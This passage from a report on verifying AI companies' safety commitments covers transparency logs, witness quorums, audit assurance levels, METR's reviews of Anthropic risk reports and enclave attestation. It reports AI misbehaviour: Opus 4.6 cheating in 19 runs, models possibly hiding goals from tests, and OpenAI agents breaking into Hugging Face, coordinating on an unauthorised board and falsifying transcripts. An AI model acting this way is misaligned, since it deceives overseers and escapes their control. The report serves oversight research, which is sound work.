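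Witnesses do not read the records, so a log also needs monitors. *A witness ecosystem*, Meunier's presentation to an internet standards group, describes monitors as checking the entries that concern them. In a log of commitments, each company could monitor what others had entered under its name, and a watchdog such as the Midas Project could monitor everything. Valsorda says that "tlogs [transparency logs] are useless without monitoring". Reading every entry is a serious burden in the huge logs of website certificates, but AI companies issue so few commitments that one person could read them all.

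### How many cosignatures to demand

A single witness could collude with the log. The usual solution is a quorum, the minimum number of cosignatures a reader requires before trusting a checkpoint.

Let *n* be the number of witnesses on the reader's list and *k* the quorum. To split the view, the log's operator needs *k* cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2*k* in total. If no witness signed both, there would be at most *n* cosignatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs both, because after signing the first checkpoint it would require a consistency proof for the second, and none exists. A split view therefore requires at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses that are dishonest, have had their keys stolen, or have suffered a software failure.

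A higher quorum makes cheating harder but allows fewer witnesses to be offline when the log needs their signatures. With seven witnesses, the trade-off is as follows.

| Cosignatures required | Witnesses that must sign both checkpoints | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 0 |

With seven witnesses, a quorum of three offers no protection against a split view. The operator could take one checkpoint to witnesses 1, 2 and 3 and a conflicting one to witnesses 4, 5 and 6, and all six could cosign honestly. With a quorum of four, a bare majority, the operator would have to corrupt at least one witness, and with a quorum of five, at least three.

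Corrupt witnesses can also do harm by refusing to sign. Let *f* be the number of corrupt witnesses a reader wants to tolerate. Protection against a split view requires 2*k* − *n* to be at least *f* + 1. The log must also be able to reach its quorum when all the corrupt witnesses refuse to sign, so *k* can be at most *n* − *f*. Substituting *k* = *n* − *f* into the first condition gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With seven witnesses, *f* is two and the quorum is five. Syta and colleagues give the same rule, 2*f* + 1 cosignatures from 3*f* + 1 witnesses, and point out that with more than 3,000 witnesses even a thousand conspirators could not split a log.

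Some logs must be available at every moment, so a low quorum suits them. Valsorda describes a policy under which ordinary users require three cosignatures out of ten. Such a log is safe only if monitors regularly receive at least eight, because any three witnesses and any eight out of ten must have at least one in common. A log of AI commitments does not need constant availability. Companies revise their policies a few times a year, and a reader can wait a day for a slow witness, so a quorum of six out of seven would be reasonable.

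These calculations assume that witnesses are independent, so seven servers under one owner should count as one witness. Valsorda's keyserver requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by a Google team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys. Geomys also runs the log. By the formula, one dishonest witness is enough to split the view, and Geomys could do so by pairing its own cosignature with Google's on one checkpoint and with Mullvad's on another. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but an AI company that ran both its policy log and one of three witnesses would have the same power.

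Who chooses the witnesses therefore matters as much as the quorum. In CoSi, the authority under scrutiny publishes the list, which would be a poor arrangement for an AI company. Letting anyone join is no better, because the company could enrol many servers under invented names. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region, giving each region its own threshold, and requiring enough regions to approve. A reader of AI commitments could group witnesses by interest instead, for example by requiring signatures from a university, a consumer group and a competitor.

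### Monitors who see the record too late

A cheating operator can get past the quorum without splitting the log. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from another logging project, describes an operator who keeps a single consistent history but hides the newest part from the monitor. The witnesses have seen checkpoints *a* to *f*, but the monitor has seen only *a* to *c*. The operator then adds a malicious record, obtains cosignatures on checkpoint *g*, and gives the victim a valid proof. The monitor keeps receiving old checkpoints and learns of the record late or never.

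No one has broken a rule, so there is no violation to prove afterwards. In the case of a commitment, a customer would hold a properly logged policy with a weakened clause while every watchdog was still reading last month's version.

Dated cosignatures let a monitor detect when it is being shown an old checkpoint. Valsorda's log publishes a freshly signed checkpoint at least once a day, even when it has no new records, so a monitor who receives nothing newer than last week's should raise the alarm. His first version lacked this check, which he later added in fifteen lines. C2SP's protocol does not yet settle how monitors should obtain cosignatures, and its editors have marked that part as under discussion. A log of commitments could avoid this gap by having each witness publish the latest checkpoint it has signed, where any monitor could fetch it.

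### Newspapers and blockchains

An older method is to print the hash so that everyone sees the same one. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta proposed linked timestamping in 1990. A timestamping service receives the hash of a document and issues a certificate that includes the hash of the previous certificate. Nobody can insert a backdated document into this chain without making every later certificate wrong. The company Surety began selling such a service in 1995. It combined the hashes it had received and printed the result each week in the classified pages of the *New York Times*.

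To check a document, its owner recalculates the chain up to the printed hash and compares the result with a library copy of the newspaper. Surety could not have altered a certificate from a past week without also altering copies of the newspaper all over the world. An ordinary timestamping service signs its certificates with a secret key, and Syta and colleagues warn that a thief with that key can forge an earlier date for any document. The newspaper record does not depend on a secret key, and it prevents split views because all readers of an edition see the same hash. Until the next printing, however, the service could still drop or reorder what it had received.

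A timestamp of either kind proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text was new or that any company had adopted it. Someone could write a fictitious OpenAI policy and get a valid timestamp for it.

Public blockchains can now serve the same purpose as the newspaper. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and anyone can pay to add a short entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system that periodically writes a 32-byte hash of its records to such a ledger. At the paper's assumed prices, one entry costs about $6.89 on the main Ethereum chain and a fraction of a cent on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there. A tracker that wrote a hash of its log once a week would pay about $358 a year on the main chain, or about 12 cents on the cheaper network.

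Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the five arrangements they compare, only a blockchain does not require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. This is a little too strong, because a reader must still learn from the operator, by some other route, which ledger and account carry the real anchors. They also say that users of a transparency log have to trust its operator, but this is true only of a log without witnesses. With a quorum of five out of seven, users have to trust only that no more than two witnesses are corrupt. They concede that a log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already have an auditor they accept.

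The ledger holds only a hash, so it cannot restore a lost document. The anchor lasts only as long as people keep the ledger running.

### What a perfect log cannot show

Every check so far concerns whether a record has changed. A log whose proofs all work can still mislead a reader in several ways.

A transparency log can contain false records. If a tracker had logged the copy of the Accord that misprinted "unintended" as "intended", anyone could have proved decades later that the misprint was in the log, unaltered. A developer could also log that outsiders had tested a model in March when nobody had. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could sign once to confirm that they had seen a statement and again, if they had been able to check it, to confirm that it was valid. A witness might refuse the second signature to two different texts that were both labelled version 3.0. C2SP's witnesses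 could not do this because they never see the records.

A reader also cannot learn from a log what nobody submitted to it. If a company promised the White House something in a private letter and logged only its public policy, the log would be flawless, but the reader would not know about the promise. Frequent checkpoints and additional witnesses would not help, because they protect only what is already in the log.

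A valid record may also be out of date. An inclusion proof for the version of Anthropic's policy that contained the pause pledge would still work today, although Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, because the proof shows only that the text is in the log. In a small log, a reader can easily search all the entries for a newer version. For large logs, Valsorda and others are developing an index that readers can check in the same way as the log, and he expects it to be ready before the end of 2026.

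A single cosignature is weak evidence too. Niels Möller asked on Sigsum's mailing list, in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, what a reader learns from one witness's signature on one checkpoint, with no history. He suggested that it shows that the witness has seen this state, and so can notice a later contradiction, but reveals nothing about the log. Under C2SP's protocol, a witness that has never signed for a log accepts the first checkpoint without any consistency proof. An operator could therefore rewrite the log's entire history on Monday and get a valid cosignature on Tuesday from a witness that started that morning. That signature becomes useful only with later ones from the same witness, or alongside those of witnesses that knew the log before Monday.

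### Logs of what AI systems do

In 2026 several researchers applied these tools to the behaviour of AI systems. Their proposals differ mainly in whether anyone outside the operator's control holds a copy of the hashes.

The *Agent Flight Recorder* is for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands and calling other software. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the operator's software checked, whether a human approved, what actually ran and what changed. It links the records in a chain, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 and writes each group's hash to a public blockchain. If a company and its customer later disagreed about whether an agent had permission to delete a database, either could show an outsider a record that the other could not rewrite.

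Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions. The chain alone caught 90 per cent of edits and deletions, missing only those to the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. Adding the Merkle trees raised this to 100 per cent. Neither could detect a fork, a second history that is internally consistent, but comparing the log with the blockchain entries exposed every one. The design almost guarantees this, since a forked history produces a different hash. The test is better evidence that the software works than that it would withstand an inventive attacker.

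An agent that acts outside the monitored channel leaves no record, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. An operator could also delay writing to the blockchain until it had edited the records, so somebody would have to watch for gaps.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which records whether an AI request passed a company's rules. It gives the caller a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk or would be lost in a crash. Waiting for the disk to protect records from crashes cut the system's speed on one computer from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Beshane is unusually frank about the limits, partly because the released prototype had not reproduced the performance claims of an earlier paper on the project.

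RuntimeGuard-AI V2 is local, and no outside witness sees its hashes. An auditor can check the records against a key obtained independently, and a customer who has kept a receipt can demand the matching record. But the company that holds the signing key could still keep two histories, leave out requests before sealing a batch, or restore an older copy of everything. Beshane says that detecting a fork in the history would require clients to compare what they had received or an external witness to take part.

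Other designs fall on either side of this line. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a proposed standard format that stores agents' records as a chain of hashes with optional signatures. It has no anchoring, so forks would go undetected. Beshane mentions SIGIL, a system that links audits of add-on skills for language models to a registry on a blockchain. *CLL* (2026), an August draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, assumes that one party writes the log and signs its checkpoints, and has a separate party check and keep them. Any local log of AI decisions could add a witness in the same way.

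These systems could help an auditor working under the Accord. If a company had anchored its monitoring records daily since January, an auditor arriving in June could confirm that nobody had rewritten them in May. The systems would not help with the promises themselves, because they record what AI systems did, not what companies said they would do.

It is unclear whether any AI company puts its own commitments into a log with outside witnesses. The commitments described so far were published on ordinary websites and social networks, and neither the Accord nor its December timetable calls for a log. Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. Valsorda added a log, privacy protections and witnesses to his working keyserver in fewer than 500 lines of code, about 40 of them for the witnesses. Public witnesses were available to sign for it for free.

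A tracker could start such a log now without asking any company. Its records would prove that the tracker had a particular file by a particular day and that nobody had altered the entry since. They would prove that the file came from the company only if the company had signed it first.

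## Auditors: what can be attested about conduct

A log can show that a policy hasn't been changed, but only someone with access to the company's internal records can tell whether the company follows it. An auditor gets that access and states a conclusion that outsiders can use without seeing the evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a combination of verification, which checks specific claims, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. For example, checking that a company ran its hacking tests before a release is verification, while measuring how well the model hacks is evaluation.

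### From a promise to a checkable claim

"We test our models for dangerous capabilities before release" is too vague to audit. The auditor first has to settle which models count (perhaps including a faster variant or a staff-only version), which tests the company meant, and what result should have stopped the release. A checkable version might be "Between January and June, the company completed the tests named in its framework on every model it released, before any customer had access." A single release without a dated test record would make this false.

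Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. Deployment logs list the releases, test records give the test dates, and interviews may reveal that a manager waived a step. The auditor must also confirm that the company released the model it tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording a statistical signature of the tested model's behaviour and comparing it with that of the model customers use.

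Some controls produce too many records to read, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose a company reviews thousands of monitoring alerts a month and a tenth of the reviews are faulty. If the auditor picks 20 reviews at random, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. With 29 reviews, it falls below 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no faults in 29 randomly chosen reviews can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than a tenth of all the reviews are faulty. The calculation does not hold if the company chose the 29 or removed faulty reviews beforehand.

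No formula can settle judgements such as whether a safeguard is strong enough, so auditors state their confidence in words. Auditors in other industries offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Roughly, limited assurance means that they found nothing to suggest the claim was false, and reasonable assurance means that they gathered enough evidence to conclude that it was true.

### Reviewing a company against its own framework

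The most direct way to audit a commitment is to check the company's conduct against its published safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how reviewers could do this. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and two of them, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

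A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while a separate adequacy review assesses whether the framework is any good. A company can therefore improve its compliance result by weakening its framework. A compliance review of Anthropic in March 2026, for example, could not have failed the company for breaking the pause pledge it had dropped in February.

Homewood and colleagues consider several kinds of reviewer, including the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), law firms, security auditors and evaluation organisations such as METR. Accountants have long experience of checking procedures and keeping clients' secrets, but few could judge the quality of a test of biological knowledge. The researchers' stronger options therefore pair a Big Four firm with specialists.

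The reviewer can compare the company's conduct with the framework as written, or turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. A sentence about protecting model weights might become separate checks on who can copy them, who approves access and whether anyone reads the access logs. The reviewer can also treat the framework as a set of processes and grade how mature each one is, which suits practices such as incident reporting that are rarely just present or absent.

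The researchers combine their options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
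| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of non-compliance | No delay | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist package, the company announces that a review happened but not whether it passed, so outsiders learn almost nothing. This is closer to witnessing than to attesting to conduct. Even under the comprehensive package, only "key stakeholders" see the detailed results.

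Reviews may still change behaviour inside the company. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They weigh these benefits against the cost, the danger of false reassurance and the risk of leaks. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

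### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much work a conclusion rests on.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
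| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to model internals, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, departures from policy in the areas sampled | Faults outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
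| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements and would typically conclude that it "found no evidence" of a certain dangerous ability. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, and could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. But it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-3 it mostly drops that assumption, and AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who expects the company to cheat whenever it can.

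Wider access also protects against what the researchers call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about what it examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and strong defenses on a public service are little evidence that the model weights are safe from theft. The researchers therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

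The researchers estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become achievable that year. No existing assessment reaches AAL-3 or AAL-4. At the time, the researchers considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

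The paper lists METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, so this classification is not fully independent, though AAL-1 is the lowest grade. METR itself calls the document a review.

### METR and the Opus 4.6 risk report

A second review, in early 2026, shows in more detail what an auditor can add. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 had assessed the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of Anthropic's computers. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

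METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses that argument but does not check whether Anthropic kept to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of an internal team's critique. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own measurements of the model's abilities and some preliminary results from unreleased tests.

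METR assessed the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were right, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as made for "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added operational security to the reasons for the fifth. It thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside, but accepted all five redactions overall and said the hidden text had not greatly influenced its conclusions. Only someone who has read both versions can tell the public whether the redactions hide weak points in the argument.

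METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It fully agreed that five of the eight routes contributed little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. But it found several parts of the reasoning weak and had two major objections.

METR thought Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals had relied on artificial scenarios without closely studying how often Opus 4.6 recognised them as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. METR agreed that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was therefore "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals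 from the tests, and the result is much less reassuring without that claim.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them. Anthropic had already published the original answers, so any careful reader could have made this criticism without special access.

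Private evidence mattered more in other cases. Anthropic told METR that an automated scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that people had then checked those tasks, so METR reduced the severity of a complaint. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. METR withdrew some complaints because of private answers, and readers have to rely on its judgement that those answers were good.

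Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review. Anyone who read only the final review would underestimate how many objections the reviewers had raised. METR published both versions and, on its web page, recommends the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026).

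The page gives only dates, not hashes, for the two versions METR reviewed, so outsiders cannot check for themselves whether a file is the one METR read. METR expected Anthropic to update its public report to resemble the 3 March version "in content", though perhaps not in exact wording.

The review took three weeks and relied largely on Anthropic's account, so it corresponds to about AAL-1. METR also said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to report before a release won't have that evidence.

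### The 2025 pilot and its checklist

The pilot lasted about ten weeks and covered two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR again agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

The pilot's distinctive tool was an assurance checklist, which METR had also used when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR wrote down ten assumptions that its conclusions depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, with a brief explanation. They included the following:

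- Nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.
- The model had not deliberately underperformed in tests at any point in training.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers so they could object to anything they knew was wrong. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with them. Anthropic did not let METR publish the answers, so outsiders know which assumptions METR tested but not how Anthropic responded to each.

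Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the episode suggests that detailed follow-up questions can catch honest mistakes even at the lowest level of assurance. METR could not, however, directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

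METR's account of the 2026 review describes written exchanges but does not mention a checklist or interviews. If the review included neither, it was less thorough in that respect than the earlier one, even though the model was more capable.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done, which tested whether auditors can reconstruct events inside a company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who spent only six days as embedded evaluators on OpenAI's premises.

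They had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again in mid-August, after they reported that the data was incomplete. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

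Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". One AI classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, more than the lower estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

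Some of the records were also false. The agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A log would have preserved the false records unchanged, so detecting them required someone to examine what the agents had been doing.

With extra time, the investigators corrected mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity. If the investigation had ended in July as planned, that error would probably have stayed in the published account.

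OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded related incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to publish thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. METR states that, except where noted, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions.

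An auditor should state its scope exactly, including the dates, because readers use it to decide what the findings leave out. Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the period that OpenAI defined as 7 to 13 July, but the full report has it starting on 26 June. The difference is small in practice because nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

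The investigation strongly supports its positive findings, such as the existence of the message board. It could not establish that nothing else had happened, because some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

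### Can testing rule out hidden aims?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that an auditor with plenty of time and honest records still cannot verify by testing that a model has no hidden objective. They reason that a model that hides an aim whenever it is tested produces the same test record as a model with no such aim. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the record which model it has, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

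They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compare the access that laws and policies presume with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and call the shortfall the audit gap. They find this gap in all seven of their main cases, which include California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The comparison involves a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries in their full inventory against the primary legal texts.

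Seth and Sankarapu object only to claims of absence. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a dangerous ability is present, or measure bias and robustness. For hidden aims, they want evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

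That would be less useful than it sounds. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The researchers propose a pilot that uses probes, disables parts of the model to see which of them produce a behaviour, and compares the model before and after safety training. They admit that a probe might give reproducible results without detecting what makes the model safe, and that the full set of checks is not yet practical on the largest models. Their example of a claim to test is that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which is much easier to check than the absence of a hidden aim.

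People who work on audits reply that deeper access can narrow the gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only query a model and read its output. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal activity, and white-box access lets them see all of it and train the model further. They argue that evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Further training might bring out an ability that the model doesn't show in ordinary tests. METR recommended a version of this to Anthropic to find out how well Opus 4.6 could learn to hide its reasoning.

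Companies could also give evaluators more time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. When testing is that short, it is hard to know whether evaluators missed something because of a basic limit on testing or because they ran out of time.

Auditors can also examine how the company built the model. The checklist answer about chain-of-thought pressure came from Anthropic's training process, and METR might never have learned of that pressure by questioning the model. An auditor who knows that training gave a model reasons to conceal its reasoning can better judge how far to trust a clean test, though this doesn't prove that the model has anything to conceal. At AAL-2, auditors would use model internals to look for deliberate underperformance and would also check the company's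 decision records.

Seth and Sankarapu answer that the access companies grant voluntarily still overwhelmingly covers behaviour, and that even full access would not make a model's internals easy to read. Neural networks pack many concepts into the same components, so a single component rarely has one clear meaning. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without evidence from the models' internals.

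METR's own findings partly support this objection, since its largest doubt about Opus 4.6 was whether the model could have hidden its goals from the tests. How much the objection matters depends on what the company promised. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to run certain tests and to delay release above a certain score, because both are things the company does. With today's methods, an auditor cannot confirm that a company kept a promise to release only models without dangerous goals.

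Signatories to the White House Accord undertook to monitor whether their models behave as intended. An auditor could attest that the monitoring ran and how much it covered. Anthropic's monitoring covered about 10 per cent of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, when METR recommended raising coverage to nearly 100 per cent. Neither level of coverage would show whether a model behaved as intended only because it knew it was being monitored.

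## Attestations made by hardware and cryptography

When an auditor reports that a model scored 51 per cent on a test, readers have to trust that the auditor ran that test on that model and recorded the result honestly. A computer can supply evidence of this instead. Either a chip signs a statement about the program it ran, or the program's operator produces a mathematical proof that the output is correct. Both methods identify the model by a hash of its weights, or something similar, so outsiders can recognise it without seeing the weights.

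### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm each design one, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Remote attestation is a way for somebody elsewhere to check what is running inside. For a test of an AI model, it works roughly as follows:

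1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The chip hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the enclave's public key, using a signing key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
3. The developer checks the report and encrypts the model's weights so that only this enclave can open them. The auditor does the same with the test questions.
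4. The enclave hashes what it has received and runs the test. The chip then signs a second report, which ties those hashes to the score.
5. A reader checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and compares the measurement with the one that the published software should give.

A reader who skips the comparison in the last step learns only that some program ran in a genuine enclave. That program could have printed a score of 99 per cent without testing anything.

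### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they used a version that stores each weight in only 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), summarising, and the handling of toxic requests (ToxicChat). For comparison, they ran the 16-bit version on a GPU without an enclave.

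| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference (running a trained model). Going by its prices, that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2, bringing the total to about 48 times that of GPU inference.

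A test that used a million tokens would cost $58, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lowest level of audit would cost at least $300,000. The delay is a bigger problem, since the same test would take more than six days instead of about 83 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

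The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because it never sees them. A transparency log gives the public the enclave's software, the hashes and one overall score.

The score varies from run to run. The same 4-bit model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on MMLU in three set-ups on ordinary processors, which the researchers attribute to randomness in how the model picks words. A developer could therefore gain a few points by repeating the test and publishing only the best score. If the log recorded every run when it started, readers could see whether any results were missing.

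### Spot checks on training

An attested test shows how a model behaved but not how the company trained it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a customer who pays a cloud company to train a secret model further on the customer's own data (fine-tuning) but cannot see whether the company did the work. Running the whole job in an enclave is impractically slow. Even for a small image model, it raised the training time from 6.8 seconds to 210.7 seconds.

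AFTUNE runs the training on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave only to check samples of it afterwards. It divides the work into blocks, for example four neighbouring layers of the model over eight training steps. The company training the model stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks. The enclave confirms that the stored numbers match the hashes, redoes the calculation for those blocks and compares the results. The weights stay with the company throughout.

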